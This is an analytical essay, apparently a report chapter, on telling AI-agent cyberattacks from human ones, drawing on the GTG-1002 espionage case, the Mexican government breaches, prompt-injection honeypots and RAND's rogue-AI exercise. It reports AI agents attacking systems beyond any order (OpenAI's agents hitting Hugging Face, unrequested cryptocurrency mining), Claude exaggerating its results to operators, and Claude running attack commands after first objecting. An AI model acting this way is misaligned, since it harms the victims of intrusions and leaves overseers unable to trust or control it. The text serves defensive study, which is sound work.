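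## GTG-1002 and honeypots: signs that a machine is at work

People also use AI agents to break into networks, so an investigator who recognises an agent still has to work out whether somebody sent it. Nobody ordered the attacks on the Medicare portal or Hugging Face, but in most of the cases below a person gave the orders, and the agents left many of the same traces.

### How Anthropic found GTG-1002

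In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Its investigators spent ten days tracing the extent of the activity, banning accounts as they found them and warning affected organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company calls the attackers GTG-1002, short for Generative Threat Group, its label for attackers who misuse AI. It confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins, and VentureBeat reports four.

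The attackers had built a program that passed tasks to several copies of Claude and kept track of the results. They chose the targets and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Claude then mapped each target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. It waited for a person's approval at a few points, such as before moving from scouting to breaking in.

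Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, with perhaps four to six important human decisions in each campaign. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for 2 to 10 minutes; in another, the figures were two to six hours and 5 to 20 minutes. The operator therefore supplied between about 1 and 14 per cent of the working time. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated its 80 to 90 per cent, which leaves out the work of preparing the attacks. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says that building the framework was the hardest part and that people had to do it. He thought the attacks would have taken a team of about ten without Claude.

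Anthropic knew that an AI was involved because the requests were going to Claude. It had to establish whether somebody was asking Claude for advice or leaving it to work alone. It relied mainly on the pace of the activity, which reached several operations a second. It also saw far more data going into Claude than text coming out, which suggested that Claude was analysing stolen files rather than writing explanations for a reader.

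Anthropic first announced that the attack peaked at thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which is at least a hundred times slower. The corrected rate still points to a machine, since nobody types several commands a second, but a victim could not have ruled out an ordinary script from the rate alone.

### The case against China, and the critics

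Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, but its full report gives no grounds for this. Klein told CyberScoop that the attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups, and that their targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. He said they mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. He also said there was other evidence that he could not disclose. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues hacking groups and their methods, says more cautiously that the group is "likely" linked to China.

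Several security researchers complained that they couldn't check any of this. Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise (the network addresses, file signatures and similar traces that other organisations use to search their systems for the same intruder). Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that the report contained no "actionable intelligence". A consultant quoted by The Stack called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know how often people had to intervene and where the model had failed.

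Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. But a chemical company without such an agreement would still have no way to find out whether it was one of the 30 targets, which is the practical objection in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*.

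The critics were right that outsiders had to take the attribution to China on trust, but they had less reason to doubt that Claude did much of the work. Anthropic had an interest in making its model look capable, but it held the records of what the model had done, and it volunteered that Claude had exaggerated its results to the operators. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose developer was looking for misuse, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. They may instead have thought Claude was the best tool available.

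The working hours are the most useful detail for recognising an AI. An AI did most of the work in this campaign, but the activity took place during office hours, apparently because people had to start the campaign and approve its next steps. An analyst who expected an AI-run attack to continue through the night would have wrongly ruled out an AI.

### Commands in one case, conversations in another

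On 10 May 2026, an intruder entered a cloud system through a flaw in marimo, a program for writing and running Python code. The intruder took the keys to a cloud account, used them to fetch another key and then copied an internal database. The cloud security company Sysdig recorded the commands. In *AI agent at the wheel*, Clark (2026), the company's director of threat research, calls this the first intrusion his team had captured that was driven by an AI agent.

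Clark concedes that speed and parallel connections are common in sophisticated scripts too, but he argues that something was composing the commands as it went along. The intruder requested six database tables whose names resembled those in Langflow, a program for building AI applications, although nothing on the server showed which program the database belonged to. One of the six, "credential", does not exist in any released version of Langflow, so Clark infers that a model had guessed the name. A note in Chinese, which he translates as "See what else we can do", appeared among the commands. The commands also put markers between results and limited their length, as if for another program to read. The intruder repeatedly took passwords and names from one result and used them in the next command.

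This is good evidence against a script written in advance for that target, but it is weaker in places than Clark suggests. The intruder had asked for a list of the database's tables eight seconds before asking for "credential". Clark doesn't report what the list contained, so the intruder may have read the name there instead of guessing it. He describes the tempo as "sub-second" and, in the same passage, as one block of commands every ten seconds. Eight sessions in 113 seconds is one every 14 seconds. A person pasting in commands as a chatbot wrote them might come close to that pace, though doing so from six addresses would be awkward. The evidence that a model wrote the commands is therefore stronger than the evidence that it worked unattended.

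The note in Chinese could easily mislead an investigator, since some models write notes in Chinese for users anywhere. Clark does not blame anybody in China.

Gambit Security, an Israeli company, identified an AI from conversations that an attacker had left on the public internet. Its researchers were looking for traces of current attacks when they found the attacker's exchanges with Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents relating to 195 million taxpayer records. Claude at first objected, calling instructions to delete logs "red flags", but eventually ran thousands of commands on government networks. The attacker also consulted ChatGPT, though OpenAI says its models refused to help. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts.

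Some officials dispute parts of the account. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. Check Point Research (2026), part of a security company, reports that a single operator, active from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, compromised nine agencies. It says researchers learned what had happened only after recovering material from servers the attacker controlled. Nobody seems to have noticed from the victims' own networks that an AI had been working in them for weeks.

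One victim was the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 recovered files, most of them AI-written hacking scripts. After breaking into the utility's office network in January 2026, the attacker told Claude to gather information about it. Claude found a server that connected the office network to the industrial control system, recognised its importance without help, read the manufacturer's documentation and tried a long list of passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the equipment that moves the water. Dragos also stresses that it has not seen AI agents disrupt infrastructure by themselves and that current models offer attackers no new industrial techniques.

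Dragos believes the attacker had no earlier plan to reach the control system. A person had ordered the intrusion, but the model identified the part of the network that could affect the water supply. If a password had worked and a pump had stopped, investigators could not have given a simple yes or no to whether a person ordered the attack, even with the whole conversation available.

### Decoys for AI agents

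A honeypot is a decoy computer that records whoever attacks it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in, so even one visit a month is suspicious. This makes a honeypot better suited to detecting a gradual campaign than an alarm that counts failed requests.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes how Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, adapted a honeypot to look for AI agents. A honeypot is a decoy server, in this case of a kind that automated programs attack constantly. The researchers planted instructions in the text the server sends to its visitors. This technique, called prompt injection, works because a language model may treat text it reads as an instruction. An ordinary script ignores the instructions and carries on as programmed. A person might follow them out of curiosity, so the researchers also measured how quickly the visitor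 responded. A model can read a passage and act on it in a second or two, while a person usually needs longer.

In about three months the decoy recorded roughly 8.1 million attacks, and the researchers identified eight of the attackers as potential AI agents. They said "potential" because they could not see what was on the other end of the connection. Even if all eight were mistakes, the test would have wrongly flagged only about one attack in a million. Nobody knows how many agents it missed, since an agent that ignored the planted text would have looked like a script.

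An error rate that low can still matter when agents are rare. Suppose the test wrongly flags one attack in a million and catches half of the agents. If 8 of 8 million attacks come from agents, it will catch four and raise eight false alarms, so only a third of its flags will be right. If 800 do, it will catch 400, and 98 per cent of its flags will be right. The trial took place before any of the attacks described above, so the same result today would deserve more trust.

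Other researchers had similar ideas around the same time. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reviews work from late 2024 in which Pasquini and colleagues used planted text to make an attacking agent sabotage itself, and Heckel and Weller used it to disrupt an agent's work. Many later designs are meant to keep the agent occupied. AgentTrap gives it false results that build on one another, and *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes honeypots that lure it into an isolated "shadow" system. In tests for *Honeyval* (2026), decoys that used a language model to write their replies fooled most hacking agents and generally held them for longer than a decoy with fixed rules, which gives the defender more behaviour to study.

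*Say Shibboleth* is about identifying which model an attacker is using, and which harness (the software that runs the model and gives it tools). This could save time, because an investigator who knows the model knows which developer to ask for records. Hugging Face took nine days to learn that it should ask OpenAI. But the investigator still wouldn't know who was running the agent, since GTG-1002 and the Mexican hacker both used Claude.

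Planted text may also become less effective. Criminals use prompt injection against people's AI assistants, so developers are training their models to ignore it. A model that ignores a criminal's planted text will probably ignore a defender's too. *Say Shibboleth* notes that some agents can already recognise likely decoys and avoid them.

### How much each sign reveals

The ratings below are rough judgements based on these cases. A sign has to distinguish an AI agent from both a person at a keyboard and an ordinary script, and several distinguish it from only one.

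| Sign | Distinguishes an agent from a person? | From an ordinary script? | In a slow attack | If the agent imitates a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Well | No | Lost | Lost |
| Activity at all hours | Poorly, because teams work shifts | No | Weaker | Lost |
| Many attempts at once | Poorly, because teams divide work | No | Lost | Lost |
| Invented facts | Fairly well, if investigators can see them | Fairly well | Kept | Partly kept |
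| Code style | Poorly, because people use AI to write code | Poorly, for the same reason | Kept | Probably lost |
| Reaction to planted text | Well, combined with timing | Well | Kept, but timing helps less | Possibly lost |

The first three are the easiest to observe and would be the least use against a gradual campaign.

Invented facts are a more durable sign of a machine than speed, because a slow attack can contain them too. Claude told GTG-1002's operators that it had obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic could read those claims, but a victim would have seen at most a failed login, which people and scripts cause all the time. If the intruder really guessed the "credential" table, it would be a rare example that a victim could see. This sign will also become less common if models make fewer mistakes.

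Code style mostly shows who wrote a program, not whether a person or an AI ran it. In the Mexican case, Claude wrote a 17,000-line hacking script and named it "BACKUPOSINT v9.0 APEX PREDATOR", but the operator could have run it by hand, as somebody may have done with LazyWiper in Poland.

Sophistication is also no longer a reliable guide to who is behind an operation, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), because individuals with AI agents now run campaigns that used to need a skilled team. This weakens one of the better signs proposed by Bollinger and colleagues, great sophistication spent on a trivial goal, because an amateur with a capable agent and no clear plan might leave the same impression.

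Signs are more convincing together if they are independent. Clark lists five features of the commands' format and argues that together they clearly point to an AI. But most of them have the same explanation, that a program was going to read the output. A person who wrote a script to collect results for another program might produce several of them. His other observations, such as the reuse of passwords from earlier results, add more evidence because they concern what the intruder chose to do next.

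An AI could imitate human hackers, but a person who wanted the authorities to blame a runaway AI could also let an agent carry out the attack and stay out of sight. Every sign in the table would then be genuine, because a machine would be doing the work.

### Evidence of an order

An AI agent may run the same commands whether or not a person directed it, so investigators need other evidence to tell whether someone did.

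Investigators usually start with the attacker's purpose. Klein inferred that a Chinese intelligence service was responsible partly from the choice of targets, which is reasonable when a person chose them but less reliable when the agent chose some. The Monterrey attacker seems to have wanted government employees' identities, but anyone who saw only the attempt on the control system would have guessed sabotage. A puzzling purpose also does not show that no person was involved. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for reasons no outsider would have guessed, but Gambit also found no clear use for the identities stolen in Mexico, where a person was certainly giving instructions.

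Payment is stronger evidence when it exists. Anthropic's 2026 report describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. In one theft, AI agents did nearly all the work, taking more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. Affiliates also claimed they could control the current in an energy company's electric-car chargers in customers' homes. A victim who saw only malfunctioning chargers might have suspected a fault or a rogue agent. A ransom demand would point to extortionists, particularly if someone later collected and spent the money. The absence of a demand would be only weak evidence against human hackers, because spies do not send them. An agent might also seek money for its own ends, as the ROME researchers' account of unrequested cryptocurrency mining suggests.

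An agent's contact with its human operator can leave traces in the timing of an attack. GTG-1002's framework stopped for approval at certain points, so a victim's logs might show a burst of scouting, a pause and then a break-in during somebody's working day. Sysdig recorded a 48-minute gap between the end of the first session and the first use of the stolen keys. Clark thinks the attacker was moving the keys from one set of tools to another, though an agent's program could also have been waiting in a queue. These traces would be slight in any case. If a campaign needs four to six decisions and each takes between 2 and 20 minutes, as in Anthropic's examples, the operator contributes between 8 minutes and two hours in total, which nobody would pick out of eight months of logs.

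The best evidence is the instructions the attacker gave the AI. Cisco Talos points out that programs such as Claude Code keep a log of the user's prompts on the machine that runs them. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes an attacker who had put his agents on somebody else's server. The owner discovered them, downloaded the attacker's entire working directory and gave it to researchers, who could read the full logs. *Say Shibboleth* mentions a decoy called BlackSea, which tries to gather intelligence by running code on the machine the attack comes from. But that machine may belong to another victim, as the outside machine in the Hugging Face attack did, and breaking into it would be illegal in many countries.

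An agent's reasoning can mislead investigators who don't have its instructions. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* describes hackers who repeatedly told the agent in Cursor, a programming tool, that they were carrying out a legitimate security test. In one chat the agent reasoned, "This is a test environment, so it is legal." OpenAI's agents were in an actual test when they attacked Hugging Face, so an investigator who recovered the Cursor agent's reasoning but not the hackers' messages could conclude that it had escaped from a company's evaluation.

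A developer's records can also be misleading or incomplete. For about three weeks, one of the ShinyHunters affiliates attacked other organisations using an AI access key stolen from a victim, so the account records would at first have pointed to the wrong company. In the Mexican case, the hacker divided the work between two developers' models, so neither developer's records would have contained the whole plan.

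An investigator may need only one message from a person to prove that somebody ordered an attack, but would need an almost complete record to prove that nobody did. METR could come close to proving that nobody had ordered what OpenAI's agents did because OpenAI had kept the test tasks, the agents' reasoning and their messages to one another. The Mexican hacker was exposed by leaving conversations where strangers could read them. A more careful criminal would leave the victim only the fast, adaptive commands as evidence.

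Clark concludes from the May intrusion that attackers are replacing their scripts with AI. He is probably right that a person was directing the agent, since people were directing the agents in Mexico and in the cases Anthropic describes. But the commands Sysdig recorded would look the same if the agent had chosen the database on its own.

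## RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise: deciding without a culprit

A government may have to respond to an attack on infrastructure before anyone knows whether a person or an AI was behind it. RAND, an American policy research organisation, simulated this situation in a 2025 exercise called Robot Insurgency. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, starting in the spring, with different participants each time, and published their findings in October.

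### Two turns

Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser, and experts briefed the group. The exercise was set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like that of 2025.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Its targets include driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power supplies. Similar attacks are happening worldwide. The government is struggling to work out who is responsible, but the group still has to advise the president.

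The second turn is set a week later. The participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems around the world and have begun to take over factories. Nobody knows their goals, and they don't communicate.

### What a wrong first choice would cost

In every run, participants spent the first turn trying to judge who was responsible, especially whether China was involved. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war that would call for an assertive response to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they thought the United States might need a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before the AI spread.

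Participants regarded these options as mutually exclusive. The first conflicts most sharply with the other two, because both a coalition against terrorists and a response to a rogue AI would need Chinese help. Smith and colleagues did not play out what would follow from a mistake, but the likely harms are fairly easy to infer.

| Government blames | Actual attacker | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| China | A rogue AI | The AI keeps spreading while the country best placed to help prepares for war |
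| China | Terrorists | A military crisis with a country that might have joined the coalition |
| A rogue AI | China | The United States shares details of its defences with the attacker |
| A rogue AI | Terrorists | Investigators search for software while the terrorists plan another attack |
| Terrorists | China | The attacker joins the coalition |
| Terrorists | A rogue AI | Police look for people while the AI spreads, but China is already cooperating |

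Wrongly blaming China could be especially hard to undo. In the scenario, other countries are under attack too, so Chinese officials might suspect the United States for the same reasons that American officials suspect China. If American forces then moved towards Taiwan, Chinese officials would probably take that as confirmation.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how sure officials should be before they act on a suspicion. Suppose that only China or a rogue AI could be responsible, and that each outcome is rated from 0 to 100, with 100 the worst.

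| Response | Cost if China did it | Cost if a rogue AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 20 | 100 |
| Cooperate with China | 70 | 20 |
| Protect systems and decide in a week | 40 | 40 |

If officials think there is a 60 per cent chance that China did it, mobilising has an expected loss of 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 100, or 52, compared with 50 for cooperating and 40 for waiting. Mobilising is therefore the worst choice, even though China is the more likely culprit. It is the best choice only when officials are more than 75 per cent sure that China did it, and cooperating is best only when they are less than 40 per cent sure.

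Waiting looks good here because a week's delay does little harm. If a rogue AI spread so fast that the harm from a week's delay was 80 instead of 40, waiting would never be the best choice. Officials should then cooperate with China if the chance of its guilt was below about 62 per cent and mobilise if it was higher, so a small change in the intelligence could reverse the policy.

Participants felt pressure to act, and said that if they were unsure whether more attacks were coming, they would favour more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. In a gradual campaign, taking another week to investigate would do less harm, but officials would first have to realise there was something to investigate.

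### What the exercise could not test

The exercise provides good evidence that officials would want different things depending on the culprit, but almost none about whether they would identify the culprit correctly. The organisers told participants who it was after a week, so nobody had to find evidence of a rogue AI or persuade a sceptical colleague.

The participants also had reason to suspect an AI from the start, whereas officials in a real crisis might not think of one. They knew that the exercise was part of a series called Day After AGI, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at any intellectual task. Their choices in the first turn included shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents.

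The groups were small, with 50 participants in all. Of these, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had a single official among 12 people, while another had 11 officials and no analysts. The organisers mostly invited people who worked on AI or national security, and changed the scenario slightly between runs. They don't report how many participants suspected China or favoured each response. By comparison, ten runs of a RAND exercise about an AI-designed virus involved 119 people, according to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026).

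The scenario differs most from a gradual campaign in how it begins. Twenty-six deaths in one city would bring a president's advisers together that day, but a pump failure in March followed by a mobile network failure in May would not.

### Deciding that there is a crisis

RAND's later exercises in Europe are more relevant to that problem. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model from a government-backed developer, for large numbers of cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model appeared, and the government had much less power to restrict it.

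The officials knew that criminals were misusing an AI, but they had not agreed when the attacks would count as a national crisis rather than a routine problem, so they spent time debating what they faced instead of responding. A threshold agreed in advance might have solved this, but better attribution would not have. For a gradual campaign, the threshold would need to be based on the number of small incidents across many organisations, because one based on the damage from a single attack would never trigger.

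The officials also depended on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. Acting against the company meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project. Similar problems could delay attribution in a real case, since the records of what an agent did may belong to a company that both its managers and its government want to protect.

In November 2026 the United States had to judge a real series of technology failures, which occurred on every weekday from Thursday 12 to Tuesday 17. The Korea Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026) lists the longest nationwide halt to flights since the attacks of September 2001, and outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA). On 18 November Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that these were separate outages caused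 by maintenance and technical changes, not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack.

Mint's *US intelligence chief rules out cyberattack* gives fairly specific official explanations: installing a router in Arkansas led to the halt in flights, a software patch stopped some NSA systems from restarting, and Apple blamed an internal update. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer thought the timing was "too coincidental". The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) reports that he asked for a red team to challenge the official explanation and report by 1 December.

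The timing could also have an ordinary explanation. The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026) reports that cybersecurity experts told Reuters companies were probably rushing to patch flaws they had recently discovered. AI tools have made such flaws easier to find. If many organisations hurry to change their systems in the same week, several may break them without any attacker being involved.

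Clayton's other argument is weaker. In Rediff's *Microsoft, FAA, bank outages unrelated, no hostile actor involved* (2026), he says officials could be "fairly confident" because they knew the signs of coordinated and state-sponsored attacks and had not seen them. The absence of those signs is good evidence against familiar attackers but less useful for ruling out an AI acting without orders, which would have no known profile.

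Nobody has published evidence that an AI attacked anything that week, and rushed maintenance is a much better explanation. A red team could test that explanation by checking whether staff planned each change that went wrong. If the router changes and patches match work orders that people remember writing, little is left to explain, but an update that nobody can account for would deserve a closer look.

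### Responding without knowing who did it

Participants in the Robot Insurgency exercise looked for what they called "no-regret" options, or steps worth taking whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

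Planning around such steps makes sense partly because attribution can take months, as it did in Poland. Most defences work equally well whether the attacker is a criminal, a spy or an AI. Some, such as spare parts and the ability to run equipment by hand, also help with ordinary faults such as a worn bearing. RAND has separately suggested that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, in which case utilities would use these preparations repeatedly.

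Such planning also makes false flags less useful. An attacker who forges evidence against China hopes to provoke a response against China. If the government's first response is the same no matter who seems guilty, the forgery achieves little until investigators have had time to examine it.

But "no-regret" is too generous a name for these measures. Participants worried about the economic and social effects of emergency measures and asked for better estimates of them. The November outages show that even patching, the most routine defence, can interrupt services when people rush it. Duration also matters, since a hospital may manage without an isolated data centre for a weekend, but hardly for the eight months of the hypothetical campaign.

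For this reason, participants wanted to be able to shut down particular systems without shutting down everything. They doubted the government could do it. Private companies own most of the equipment, some of it comes from abroad, and officials had no clear picture of which infrastructure was most vulnerable. Some participants suggested building physical off switches into machines, since an attacker who controlled the software could ignore a remote command. Others worried about security and civil rights. In two runs, participants disagreed about whether the public should destroy suspect machines or leave them alone in case they were needed for the recovery.

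The main argument against relying on such measures is that they protect the target without stopping the AI. After Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents, agents in OpenAI's research environment went on to attack OpenAI's own systems. To end an attack, somebody has to find the computers that run the model and switch them off, or cut off the agents' access to them. Even the plan to isolate suspect data centres works only if officials know which ones to suspect. If 700 agents need only about 35 chips, as estimated earlier, almost any large data centre could run them.

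This argument is correct, but finding the computers is easier than naming a culprit. Investigators can trace a connection from a broken controller to a server without knowing who rents the server. Its owner can disconnect it without deciding whether a spy or a piece of software was using it. Most of this work is at what Rid and Buchanan call the technical level, so investigators and server owners can do it before anyone decides who is responsible.

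Following the trail could still take a long time. The first server may be a hijacked machine that only passes on commands, like the one OpenAI's agents used as a base against Hugging Face. Disconnecting it would hinder the agents, but the model would still be running elsewhere. Each further step may require another company's records or another government's help.

Participants asked for tools that would let the government analyse an AI model quickly, trace an agent to its origin or owner, and tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They recognised that AI companies employ most of the people who could do this, and that the government might need to partner with them. A partnership would be valuable, but if the agent belonged to one of those companies, the government would be asking a suspect to help with the investigation.

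In the second turn, participants also wanted to counterattack. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area. Locating the AI accurately would matter more with the more destructive options, because they would also disable unrelated equipment.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

Participants in all four runs said that dealing with a rogue AI would require international cooperation, including with China. They thought a back channel would work better if the two governments set it up beforehand and became familiar with the danger.

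Eleven months after RAND published its report, the two governments agreed to create something like this. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. It announced a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, with the next exchange due by November.

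The announcement left most practical questions open. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek article, notes that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the countries were still establishing the channel. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

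Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington tightened restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. By late November there was no public sign that the incident channel was working.

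In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. If they keep to it, this would rule out the most automatic kind of mistaken retaliation, such as the "cyber dead hand" that Dubber and Lazar describe, but a person could still retaliate against the wrong country.

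In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that the two governments would likely use the channel if an AI agent broke into computer systems in either country. He adds that both would first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shut down a hospital.

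Triolo's point about reporting matters because a government can pass on only what it knows. OpenAI waited 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare break-in. If an American company's agent had entered a Chinese network instead, the State Department could not have warned Beijing until the company told someone in Washington.

Both suggested triggers would miss much of a gradual campaign. Triolo's requires somebody to recognise the intruder as an AI agent, which is the step most likely to fail, and Chan's requires serious harm, which a single failed pump would not cause. The channel would be more useful if either side could also use it to ask about events it did not understand. For example, an American official could send Beijing the address of a suspicious server in China and ask whether anyone there knew what it was running.

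Beijing might not answer truthfully. If Chinese hackers had attacked the pump, their government could use the channel to blame a runaway AI, and American officials would find that hard to disprove. The officials could still ask China to disconnect the server. If China agreed and the attacks stopped, the pumps would be safer no matter who had been responsible. A refusal would be some evidence about who was behind the attacks.
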